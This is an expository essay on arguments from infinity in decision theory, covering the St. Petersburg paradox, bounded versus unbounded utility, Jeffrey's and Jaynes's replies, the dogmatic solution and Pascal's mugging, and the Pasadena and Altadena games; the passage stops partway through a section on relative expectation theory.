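# Arguments from infinity in decision theory: when they are legitimate objections

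## Expected utility and the form of an argument from infinity

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. For three centuries, mathematicians, economists and philosophers have tested that rule, and later its rivals, on imaginary cases that contain something infinite: a game with no last round, a prize with no upper limit, an endless row of people. An *argument from infinity* is an objection to a theory based on what it implies, or fails to imply, about such a case. Some writers think these arguments refute the theories, while others think they only show where a model built for finite cases stops applying. The oldest comes from a puzzle that the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, which already raises most of the issues people still argue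 about.

### Expected utility

The probability of an outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely it is. Its utility is a number that measures how good it is for the agent. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a Latin paper of 1738, explained why the sum should run over utilities and not over money. In his example, a lottery ticket yields nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, so its expected payoff is 10,000. Bernoulli thought that a very poor man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He explained this by proposing that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion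 to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth.

Suppose the poor man owns 100 ducats. If he keeps the ticket, he will end up with either 100 or 20,100, and the average of the logarithms of those sums is the logarithm of about 1,418. The ticket is therefore worth about 1,318 ducats to him, so he should take the 9,000. For a man who owns 100,000 ducats, the ticket is worth about 9,545 by the same calculation, so he should buy it.

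### The St. Petersburg game

In the modern form of Nicolaus's puzzle, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. Heads comes first on toss n with probability 1/2^n. The expected payoff is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payoff, and the game has no maximum length, so the expected payoff is infinite. An agent who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price for a single game. But half of all games pay $2, three quarters pay no more than $4, and the chance of winning more than $1,000 is 1 in 512. Robert Martin's older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.

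Logarithmic utility makes the sum finite. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm, the term for toss n becomes n × log 2 / 2^n. The series 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... adds up to 2, so the game has an expected utility of 2 × log 2, or log 4, and is worth as much as a sure $4. Bernoulli also took account of what the player already owns. He valued his version of the game, which paid half as much on each toss, at 2 ducats for a player with nothing, about 4 for one with a hundred ducats, and 6 for one with a thousand. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached much the same idea in 1728. In one version of his proposal, every sum above 2^24 ducats counts as no better than 2^24, and the game is worth 13 ducats. In the other, utility is the square root of money, and the game is worth about 2.9.

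Karl Menger showed that the paradox returns under logarithmic utility if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the logarithm. His essay was essentially complete by 1923 and came out in German in 1934. It appears in English as Menger (1979), in *The role of uncertainty in economics*. The table below uses Martin's version, in which the game pays 10^(2^n) dollars and utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize.

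| First heads on toss | Probability | Ordinary prize | Adds to expected log utility | Enlarged prize | Adds to expected log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 0.1505 | $100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 0.1505 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 0.1129 | $100 million | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 0.0753 | $10^16 | 1 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.602, the logarithm of 4. The last column has no finite sum.

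The same problem arises for any utility function that rises without limit as money increases, not only for the logarithm. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the general argument in 1951. For every n, such a function assigns some amount of money a utility of 2^n. If the game pays that amount when heads first comes up on toss n, each term in the expected utility is again 1, so the total is infinite. Cramer's square root, for example, gives an infinite expected utility when the prizes are 4^n ducats. His cap on utility avoids the problem, because if no outcome is worth more than M units, no gamble can have an expected utility above M. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, concludes that only a bounded utility function avoids the problem, and that the many proposed solutions are disguised attempts to justify the bound.

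Ole Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, disputes the result, arguing that Menger counted the gains but left out the ticket price. In Menger's game, a player with wealth W ends up with W × e^(2^n) if the ticket is free. If the player must pay, there is a finite price at which the worst outcome leaves nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with logarithmic utility should refuse to play at that price. This is correct for the logarithm, which is unbounded below as well as above, but it does little to defend unbounded utility in general. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, restores Menger's proof by dropping the price and comparing the game with an arbitrarily large sure sum. Any sure sum has finite utility and the game has infinite expected utility, so the agent should prefer one play of the game to any sure sum.

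Philosophers now usually state the prizes in units of utility rather than money, with 2^n units for a first heads on toss n. No theory about the value of a dollar can then make the expected utility finite.

### What "infinite" may mean

A case can be infinite because it has infinitely many outcomes, but this does not by itself create a problem for expected utility. For example, a game that pays $1 if a fair coin first lands heads on an odd-numbered toss, and nothing otherwise, has infinitely many outcomes, but its expected payoff is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ..., or two thirds of a dollar.

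Utility may also be *unbounded*, meaning that it is finite for every outcome but has no upper limit across outcomes. Martin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a life insurance policy that pays $100 for every birthday the insured person has passed, without limit. An insurer can price it because the chance of reaching a great age falls faster than the payment grows. So payments without a ceiling need not produce an infinite expectation, but they make it possible to build a gamble that has one. The St. Petersburg game is such a gamble, though every prize in it is finite. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* warns that it is a mistake to dismiss the game on the ground that no prize could be infinitely good.

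A single outcome has *infinite utility* if its value is greater than every finite amount. Such an outcome causes problems even when there are only two possible outcomes. Martin's example is heaven. Suppose that each good deed raises a person's chance of getting there by one percentage point, starting from zero. One good deed then has an expected utility of 0.01 × ∞, and a hundred have 1 × ∞. These are equal, so expected utility gives the person no reason to do more than one good deed.

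The difference between infinite and unbounded utility matters because some replies work only against infinite utility. Standard expected utility theory includes a continuity axiom: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be $1, B be $2 and C a prize of infinite utility. A gamble with any positive chance of C is better than $2, and one with no chance of C is just $1, which is worse. No gamble is exactly as good as $2, so the axiom excludes C. It does not exclude any individual St. Petersburg prize. Whether it excludes the game as a whole depends on whether it should cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, which is part of the dispute.

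### The form of the argument

An argument from infinity consists of a theory T, an infinite case C, a verdict V that follows from T in C, and the claim that V is unacceptable. If V does follow and is unacceptable, T is false. In the St. Petersburg argument, C is the game and V is that the agent should pay any finite amount to play.

T needs more care because it is rarely a single claim, and even a successful argument leaves open which part of it to reject. Here T includes the rule of maximising expected utility and the assumption that utility is unbounded. Arrow kept the rule and concluded that a rational agent's utility function has an upper bound. Someone more committed to unbounded utility could use the same argument to reject the rule.

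A defender of T can resist the argument in four places. One is the case C, which may be impossible, or possible but irrelevant to how anyone should choose. For example, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, because no bank is large enough to cover the possible winnings.

Another reply is that C makes sense but T was not meant to apply to it. For example, one could limit expected utility theory to acts with finitely many possible consequences. Martin's insurance policy counts against this limit, because it has infinitely many possible consequences but can still be priced sensibly. Any such limit needs some reason besides avoiding the paradox.

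Or one can accept V. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, quoted in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, give an argument for doing so. If the game is called off when heads has not come by the tenth toss, it is worth 10, and if it is called off after the eleventh, it is worth 11. The full game never pays less than any of these truncated games, so it is at least as good as each of them and therefore worth more than any finite amount. Anyone who rejects V has to say which step fails. It may also help that the intuition against V is less firm than it looks. Martin imagines a cash machine that pays out whatever amount its owner types in, for ever and free of charge, and hardly anyone would stop bidding for it at $25.

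The remaining reply is that rival theories have the same problem. Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, gives small probabilities less weight than expected utility theory does. If a probability p counts only as p², the ordinary St. Petersburg game has a modest value. But if the prizes are 4^n units, the value is infinite again, so Buchak also assumes that some probabilities are too small to matter at all. If a rival shares the problem, the problem is no reason to prefer that rival to T, though it is also no evidence that T is true. Often the objector wanted only to establish a reason to prefer the rival.

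### Reductio and modelling limitation

A *reductio* is an argument that a set of premises is false because it implies something absurd or contradictory. For example, suppose a village barber shaves all the men of the village who do not shave themselves, and no others. If he shaves himself, then he does not, and if he does not, then he does, so there can be no such barber.

A theory has a *modelling limitation* when the mathematics used to state it fails in some case but its central claim is unaffected. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the force between two bodies is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the bodies are treated as points, the formula gives no finite force when the distance is zero. This is no reason to doubt that the Earth attracts the Moon, because treating planets as points is a simplification that is only unsuitable at very short distances.

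One useful test of whether the St. Petersburg game exposes a modelling limitation or a deeper fault is whether someone can repair the mathematics and keep the theory's central claim. The result is mixed. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game however the coin falls, so it is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected utility, and comparing the two totals cannot show the difference. Colyvan's repair is to take the difference in utility for each outcome, weight it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. The total is 1 in favour of Petrograd. Probabilities still weight utilities as before, so this part of the trouble looks like a modelling limitation. When the same method is used to compare the St. Petersburg game with a sure sum of k units, the outcome in which the game ends on toss n contributes 1 − k/2^n, and the total is infinite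 for every k. The repaired theory still implies that the agent should give up any sure sum to play. If that verdict is wrong, the problem is more than a modelling limitation.

### Contradiction, bad verdict and silence

Objectors who say that a theory "breaks down" in an infinite case may mean any of three different results. The most serious is a contradiction. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the usual St. Petersburg argument does not contain one, but it builds a stronger version that does. Its premises are that it is rational to pay more than any finite amount of utility for the game, that the buyer knows the prize will be finite, and that it is not rational to pay more for something than one knows one will receive. These cannot all be true, whatever anyone's intuitions about gambling. The contradiction does not show which premise is false, and the entry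 suggests that Hájek and Nover would reject the last.

A counterintuitive verdict is weaker evidence against a theory than a contradiction is. The verdict that one should pay any finite amount to play is consistent, and it counts against expected utility theory only as far as there is reason to trust the feeling that it is wrong. That feeling may partly reflect doubt that anyone would pay the larger prizes, or an inability to imagine them.

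Sometimes the theory gives no answer. In the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which gains alternate with losses, the sum of the terms depends on the order in which one adds them, so the game has no expected utility. If the theory gives no answer only for such games, it can still be right about every other gamble, and the natural conclusion is that it is incomplete and needs a supplement. But the gap may extend to ordinary choices. If an agent gives even a tiny probability to ending up in such a game whatever it chooses, its ordinary options may have no expected utility either.

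## Must decision theory answer for infinite cases?

The quickest way to avoid all of these problems is to deny that anyone could play the St. Petersburg game. Jeffrey did this in *The Logic of Decision*, where he wrote that anyone who offers the game "is a liar". If he was right, the game gives us no reason to change the theory.

### Jeffrey's reply and the agent's beliefs

Jeffrey imagined the US Treasury printing enough money to cover the prizes, but argued that the inflation would make the largest prizes worth so little that the game would have a finite expected utility. He thought that much the same applied to prizes that money cannot buy, such as 2^n more years of life in good health.

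Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, examines this reply by the standards of Jeffrey's own theory. In that theory, a choice depends on the agent's degrees of belief, or *credences*, whether or not they fit the facts. It therefore does not matter that no bank could cover the prizes if a rational agent could think that one might. Even if the agent has only a one-in-a-trillion credence that the offer is genuine, the expected payoff is a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinite.

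To block the paradox through credences alone, the agent has to give a genuine offer a credence of exactly zero. No axiom of probability requires this, and it violates *regularity*, the requirement to give every logically contingent possibility some positive probability, since a genuine offer involves no contradiction. It also fits badly with Jeffrey's other views. He held that a person need never be completely certain of anything outside logic and mathematics, but on this proposal every rational person is certain that nobody will ever offer the St. Petersburg game or any variant of it, such as the same game with an extra dollar on each prize.

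Jeffrey also once suggested that there is an upper limit to how good the prizes could be. A limit on utility makes the expected utility finite. But Jeffrey's theory derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, and the preferences determine a single set of probabilities only if the utilities have no limit in either direction. Hájek points out that if all rational agents had bounded utility, none of them could therefore have precise credences in this theory. This is a problem for Jeffrey more than for bounded utility in general. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, for example, yield precise probabilities and also imply that utility is bounded.

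Hájek thinks Jeffrey really had in mind a joint limit on probabilities and utilities. Prizes may grow at any rate, provided the agent's credences fall fast enough to keep every expected utility finite. But the agent then has to check what prizes are on offer before it can form an opinion about a coin. If the prize rises by one dollar with each toss, the agent can believe both that the coin is fair and that the bank will pay, but if the prize doubles with each toss, it cannot believe both. The agent may also have to violate David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that credences should match what one expects the objective chances to be.

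A defender of Jeffrey can say that the agent doubts the bank, not the coin. An agent may accept that heads has a 1/2^100 chance of first coming up on toss 100, and still think it much less likely that this will happen *and* that the bank will then pay 2^100 dollars. This is sensible, but the expected payoff is finite only if the doubt grows quickly enough with the size of the prize. Suppose the agent's credence that the bank can pay the prize for toss n is 1/n, and that the bank otherwise pays nothing. The agent is then 90 per cent sure that the bank cannot pay $1,024, and certain that its funds are finite. But the expected payoff is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which has no finite sum. If the credence is instead 1/n², the expected payoff is about $1.64.

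Most people would be far more sceptical than either of these agents about a debt of 2^100 dollars, so Jeffrey's reply may well explain why nobody needs to pay a fortune for an actual offer. But it does not show that an agent who trusts the bank is irrational, since such an agent violates no rule of probability.

Valuing the game infinitely does violate Jeffrey's preference axioms, which together imply that no prospect with positive credence has infinite utility. Hájek doubts that all of these axioms are requirements of rationality. Transitivity (if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C) probably is one, but continuity and completeness look more like assumptions made for mathematical convenience. But he also gives an argument in their favour. An agent that values the game infinitely will pay a million dollars to play it, and will just as readily pay a million dollars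 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it, or for any smaller positive chance.

Hájek compares this to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Here the seller cannot guarantee the loss but can make it as probable as he likes. On this view, the St. Petersburg game is a reason to accept the axioms that exclude it. This may be a better defence of the theory than Jeffrey's, but it depends on how an agent should choose rather than on how much money there is in the world.

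### Infinite sets as limits of finite ones

In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1994) blames most paradoxes on the careless use of infinite sets and quantities. His rule, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later took up, is that "passage to a limit should always be the last operation, not the first". He would do the arithmetic with a finite number of terms, n, and only then see how the result behaves as n increases. The lecture slides *Probability Theory revisited* quote his claim that anyone who uses only finite sets, and infinite sets that are well-behaved limits of finite ones, avoids paradoxes automatically.

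Jaynes illustrates the danger with a trick for proving that any series adds up to any number. Take 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to 1, and suppose someone wants to prove that it adds up to 7. Let s_n be the sum of the first n terms, with s_0 = 0. Term n is then (s_n − 7) − (s_(n−1) − 7). In the whole series, s_1 − 7 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later s_n − 7. If these all cancel, only −(s_0 − 7) is left, which is 7. The mistake is to cancel infinitely many terms at once. After n terms, s_n − 7 is also left over, so the total is s_n, which approaches 1.

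His main example is about probability. Someone picks a cell at random from a grid with infinitely many columns and rows, and we want the probability that its column number is lower than its row number. In column 5, every row satisfies the condition except the first five, so the probability for that column seems to be 1, and the same reasoning applies to every other column. But in row 5, only the first four columns satisfy it, so the probability for that row seems to be 0, as it does for every other row. The overall probability would then have to be both 1 and 0.

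The paradox does not arise on a finite grid. If there are as many rows as columns, the probability approaches 1/2 as the grid grows. With twice as many rows as columns it approaches 3/4, and with twice as many columns as rows it approaches 1/4. The answer depends on the ratio of columns to rows, which the infinite version does not specify. Jaynes concludes that the paradox results only from discarding needed information.

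His rule removes contradictions that come from mishandled sums. It helps much less with the St. Petersburg game, where the verdict does not come from that mistake. The truncated games in Hájek and Nover's argument already follow the rule, because the value of each is a finite sum, and these values still increase without limit as the games get longer.

The Pasadena game is closer to the grid, since its total depends on the order in which one adds the terms. By Jaynes's rule, nobody should assign it a value without first specifying an order. But the game does not come with one, since the coin determines what the player receives regardless of how anyone lists the outcomes. Nover and Hájek (2004), who introduced the game in *Vexing Expectations*, consider and reject the reply that one order is privileged. So the rule explains why the game has no expected utility, but it does not help an agent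 who has to decide whether to play.

### Approximations and idealisations

Even if truncated games have a limit, we may not be able to learn about long finite ones from the infinite game. A distinction from Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) is useful here. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the system being studied. An *idealisation* is a second system, real or fictional, whose properties give an inexact description of the first.

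Norton's *Infinite Idealizations* applies this to statistical physics, which studies systems with a very large but finite number of components. Many properties of such a system approach stable values as the number of components grows, and a physicist can approximate them by taking the limit of each property, without introducing a system with infinitely many components. An infinite system may have unexpected or even inconsistent properties, which would make it useless as an idealisation.

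*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) contains a puzzle that shows how much an infinite case can differ from a long finite one. At noon a bank gives a man ten roubles, numbered 1 to 10, on condition that he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him the next ten, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. It makes the same offer at 12:45 and so on, at ever shorter intervals before one o'clock. After n rounds he has 9n roubles, a number that grows without limit. But at one o'clock he has none, because he burned each rouble n in round n. A man who stopped after a million rounds would have nine million roubles, so the endless deal, which leaves him with nothing, is a poor idealisation of a long one.

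The St. Petersburg game has a similar gap. A truncation with n tosses has an expected value of n and can pay as much as 2^n, so a buyer who pays the expected value always has some chance of a profit. In the full game, the expected value is infinite but every prize is finite, so every prize is smaller than the expected value. The contradiction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives from the game depends on this fact, because one of its premises is that nobody should pay more for something than they know they will receive. This isn't true of any truncation, so the contradiction is no reason to distrust expected utility in long finite games, though it may still count against a theory that is supposed to cover the full game too.

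### Restricting the theory to finite cases

One could say that decision theory is not meant to cover infinite cases. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss banning decisions with infinitely many options, requiring rational agents to have an upper bound on their utility, and ignoring agents who divide their credence among infinitely many possibilities. They call this a "craven line of retreat" and would accept it only as a last resort. They think such restrictions seem ad hoc and would not reveal what their six puzzles about infinity have in common. Nover and Hájek, who complain that decision theory "goes silent when we want it to speak" about the Pasadena game, also reject restricting it to finitely many possible states of the world or to bounded utility.

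The charge of being ad hoc is more convincing against some of these restrictions than others. A limit on the number of outcomes would exclude harmless cases such as Martin's insurance policy. Someone who insists on a last toss also has to say which toss is the last. The St. Petersburg game is worth 20 units if it is the twentieth and 1,000 if it is the thousandth, so the theorist in effect chooses the game's price by choosing the last toss. The charge is weaker against an upper bound on utility, since some of the arguments for such a bound have nothing to do with avoiding this paradox.

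A view called *conceptual realism* offers a more principled way to limit what a theory has to cover. Savage's theory, like most theories of rational choice, assumes an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Yet some defenders of Bruno de Finetti's account of probability dismiss arguments about infinitely many bets because nobody could place them all. This looks like a double standard, since nobody could draw infinitely many conclusions either. Conceptual realism tries to apply one standard to both, allowing an idealisation as long as theorists can conceive of what they are asking the ideal agent to do. People draw some consequences of their beliefs, so they have a fair idea of what it would be to draw all of them.

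It is unclear how anyone would bet on a *non-measurable set*, a set of points so irregular that length, area and volume in the ordinary sense do not apply to it. The usual illustration is the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is divided into a few such pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Savage wanted a probability for every set of possible states, including non-measurable ones. Conceptual realism is a reason to leave them out, and little is lost by doing so because practical decisions do not involve them.

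This would dispose of one of the puzzles in Arntzenius and colleagues. A mathematician has coloured a square dartboard so that every vertical line is almost entirely black and every horizontal line almost entirely white, which is possible only if the black points form a non-measurable set. Someone throws a dart at random. Hansel learns only the colouring of the vertical line the dart hit, and bets $2 to win $1 that the point is black. Gretel learns only the colouring of the horizontal line it hit, and bets $2 to win $1 that the point is white. One of them wins $1 and the other loses $2, so together they lose $1 on every throw.

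One could reasonably draw no lesson from a dartboard that nobody can picture, but Arntzenius and colleagues show that an ordinary board leads to a similar sure loss if an agent can make infinitely many conditional bets. The weird colouring is therefore not the only source of the trouble. Conceptual realism also gives no reason to dismiss the St. Petersburg game, because a coin and a rule for doubling the prize are much easier to conceive of than an agent that knows every logical truth.

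### Idealisation in normative models

Jeffrey's reply could also be a claim about models. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are idealisations that theorists adopt for convenience. He compares them with the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible, and with the practice in celestial mechanics of ignoring the gravity of distant bodies. An incompressible-fluid model is useful even though it gives wrong answers for a gas under changing pressure. One might likewise say that expected utility theory is useful even if it gives wrong answers for games with infinite banks.

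It is hard to tell when a model of this kind has gone wrong. An engineer who treats water as incompressible can measure the flow through a pipe, compare it with the prediction, and find the pressures at which the error becomes too large. A model of how people ought to choose is *normative*, and no comparable measurement exists. If few people would pay $25 for the St. Petersburg game, this is evidence about how people behave. If the theory implies that they should pay more, its defender can say that they are making a mistake.

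That leaves judgements about particular cases, and general principles such as dominance (an option that turns out at least as well in every state, and better in some, is better). These conflict in the St. Petersburg game. Most people judge it absurd to pay a very high price to play, while Hájek and Nover's comparison with the truncated games supports paying it. Someone who says the game is outside the model's range has to argue for this, because there is no measured error to point to. Beck and Jahn remark in *Normative Models and Their Success* that philosophers have debated at length what makes a descriptive model successful, but have hardly discussed the question for normative models.

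Putting back what a model left out can partly substitute for measurement. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, says that normative models of choice progress when theorists make them more general by removing idealisations where they can. If the bank in the St. Petersburg game has limited funds, the game is worth only a modest sum. The advice to pay any price therefore depends on assuming an inexhaustible bank, and nobody should follow it when buying a ticket from a bank they know to be finite. For such tickets, this is good evidence of a modelling limitation. But limiting the bank's funds in the model does not help an agent who has some credence that the bank is inexhaustible, which was Hájek's objection to Jeffrey.

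Brian Weatherson's *The End of Decision Theory* takes a more radical view of what the model is for. It argues that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider actually decides, and that its purpose is to help explain how real people behave. Weatherson thinks people should not generally imitate this decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because it differs from them. If he is right, it is not a serious objection that following the theory in the St. Petersburg game would be a bad idea, because the theory is not meant as advice. But this reply only helps those who agree with him about the theory's purpose. He acknowledges that many philosophers talk as if it were meant to help people make better decisions, and anyone who holds that view still needs to know what the theory implies for an agent who takes the offer seriously.

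### The dogmatic solution

Another response is to accept what Hájek saw as a drawback of Jeffrey's reply and give extreme prospects a probability of zero, or one so low that they never affect the agent's choices. Critics call this the dogmatic solution, and some of its defenders have accepted the name.

Part of dogmatism's appeal is that the alternatives are so bad. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2020) shows that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure good for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize. A timid theory in some cases recommends against accepting a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a larger prize, however large. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The dogmatist accepts a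 reckless theory but starts from beliefs that make reckless choices rare in practice.

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use magic powers to bring about an enormous benefit in return. If the victim's credence in the promise stays the same however much the stranger promises, the stranger can make it worth handing over the wallet by promising enough. But if the victim's credence that the stranger can deliver V units of value is never more than 1/V, the promise has an expected value of at most 1, however large V is.

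A penalty of this size is not enough for the St. Petersburg game, where the probability falls as fast as the prize grows, so every prize adds 1 to the expected utility. The total is finite only if the agent's credence falls faster than the prize grows. If the agent gives a prize of 2^n a credence of 1/4^n, for instance, the expected utility is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or 1. For a single prize of infinite utility, such as heaven, the credence must be zero to keep the expected utility finite.

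It is unclear what would justify such beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, appealed to life experience: people's actions usually have modest effects, so one should start by assuming that a very large effect is extremely improbable. This is reasonable for ordinary promises, but a lifetime of ordinary decisions may not justify near-certainty about claims of a completely different kind. Reasoning this way might also make someone too confident that unprecedented disasters will not happen.

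A bolder defence compares the dogmatic solution with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Imagine a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If one began by giving every possible sequence of 100 tosses the same probability, heads and tails are still equally likely on the last toss, since one sequence of each kind remains. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, one has to assume at the outset, without evidence, that some sequences are more probable than others. The dogmatist says the ban on extreme prospects is the same kind of assumption. Without it, an agent with unbounded utility cannot compare its options, and if the ban turns out to be a mistake, the agent was doomed in any case.

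The comparison with Occam's razor proves too little in one respect. Many other assumptions would also make learning possible, so usefulness does not single out any one of them. The claim that the agent was doomed anyway also seems wrong. The agent could give up unbounded utility, or it could ignore very small probabilities when it chooses, without pretending that they are zero. Both options have drawbacks, but the dogmatist needs to explain why they are worse than dogmatism.

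The usual objection to the dogmatic solution is that people should form beliefs from the evidence and then use those beliefs to choose, whereas the dogmatist rejects a possibility because of the choices it would lead to. One reply is that probabilities only describe how a person is disposed to choose, which is close to how Savage defined them. Giving the stranger's powers a probability of zero then just means that one will not stake anything on them. This answers the charge of wishful thinking, but if the probability only describes a policy of ignoring the stranger, it cannot also be the reason the policy is rational.

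No evidence can change a probability of zero, which is also a defect. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who gave eternal life a probability of zero, then woke up in what seemed to be heaven and was still there thousands of years later, would have to remain certain that it would end. Evidence can, however, raise a very small probability. Suppose someone begins with a credence of 1 in 10^100 that the stranger has magic powers, and the stranger then correctly predicts 333 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of doing this by luck is below 1 in 10^100, so if trickery is ruled out, magic is now more likely than luck.

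A dogmatist can take a weaker position and give zero probability only to the claim that one's own choices affect an infinite amount of value. The person in heaven may then believe that heaven will last forever, but must still be certain, whatever happens, that none of their choices could affect how long it lasts.

All of this concerns cases in which people have to work out the probabilities themselves. The trilemma in Beckstead and Thomas is about how to rank prospects whose probabilities are given, so the dogmatist can't respond by adjusting their beliefs. Someone who dismisses every mugger still has to say whether a real one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize is better than a sure good.

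## Gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined

An agent cannot always rank gambles by their expected utility, even when the probabilities are known. The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected utility. Other games have no defined expected utility, and decision theorists have proposed more than half a dozen extensions of expected utility theory to deal with them.

### The Pasadena and Altadena games

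In Nover and Hájek's Pasadena game, from *Vexing expectations*, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, as in the St. Petersburg game. If heads first comes up on toss n, the player gains 2^n/n units of utility if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even, so the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n. The Altadena game's payoff is one unit higher for every n.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena payoff | Adds to the sum | Altadena payoff |
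|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 11/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 37/5 |

In the order of the table, the terms for the Pasadena game are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., which add up to ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. But suppose someone adds the same terms in a different order, with two positive terms for each negative one:

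1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ...

The rearranged series sums to (3/2) ln 2, or about 1.04. Halving every term of the original series gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which sums to (1/2) ln 2. We then add this to the original series, matching terms of the same size. The −1/2 and 1/2 cancel, the two −1/4 terms add to −1/2, the −1/6 and 1/6 cancel, and the two −1/8 terms add to −1/4. The result is the rearranged series, which contains every term of the original exactly once. A different rearrangement, with one positive term for every four negative ones, sums to zero.

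Mathematicians call a series like this *conditionally convergent*. It has a finite sum in its original order, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms alone to minus infinity. Reordering the terms can therefore make the series sum to any number. To get 100, for example, one can add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below 100, then positive terms again, and so on. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 100. The order would make no difference if the absolute values of the terms had a finite sum.

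Nothing in the Pasadena game determines the order in which to add its terms, so ln 2 seems no better a candidate for its expected utility than any other number. The same is true of the Altadena game, whose terms add up to 1 + ln 2 in their natural order but can add up to any other number if rearranged. Since neither game has an expected utility, the theory does not rank them, even though Altadena always yields one more unit of utility than Pasadena would on the same coin tosses.

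### What the games show

Colyvan argued in 2006 that the decision whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed, and recommended using several decision rules, with dominance reasoning alongside expected utility. On this view, we can rank Altadena above Pasadena by dominance without assigning a value to either. In *Perplexing expectations* (2006), Nover and Hájek defended the problem as well posed. They agreed that the existing axioms of preference leave the game's value open, but suggested that further axioms might settle it.

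Nover and Hájek seem to be right that the problem is not ill-posed. An ill-posed question usually lacks some piece of information, as Jaynes's grid lacked a ratio of columns to rows. The rules of the Pasadena game fix the player's payoff for every run of the coin and the probability of each run, which is all that expected utility theory uses. Dominance is also little help in choosing between the Pasadena game and a sure dollar, because each turns out better in some cases.

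Alan Baker, in *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007), thinks that decision theory gives too many answers to the Pasadena game, one for each order of summing the terms, and that its answer should depend on the order. This defence does not work for his Alternating St. Petersburg game, in which the player wins 2, loses 4, wins 8, loses 16 and so on. The terms of its expected utility are 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., so even in the natural order the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

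In 2008 Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms are compatible with any finite values for the Pasadena and Altadena games. The independence axiom requires that if A is better than B, a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, other things being equal. This connects the value of a gamble to the values of the gambles from which one can build it in finitely many steps, such as tossing a coin to decide which of two gambles to play. No finite mixture of well-behaved gambles produces the Pasadena game, and none that includes the Pasadena game produces Altadena. The axioms therefore allow an agent to value Pasadena at a million and Altadena at minus a million. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, find it weird that an agent could satisfy the axioms and still prefer Pasadena to Altadena.

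Fine's proof helps the theory by showing that the games do not make its axioms contradict each other. But it also hurts the theory by showing that anyone who wants to rank Altadena above Pasadena has to add something to the axioms.

### Adding up differences

Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which ranks Petrograd above St. Petersburg, also ranks Altadena above Pasadena. Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena in every state, so the probability-weighted differences in payoff add up to 1.

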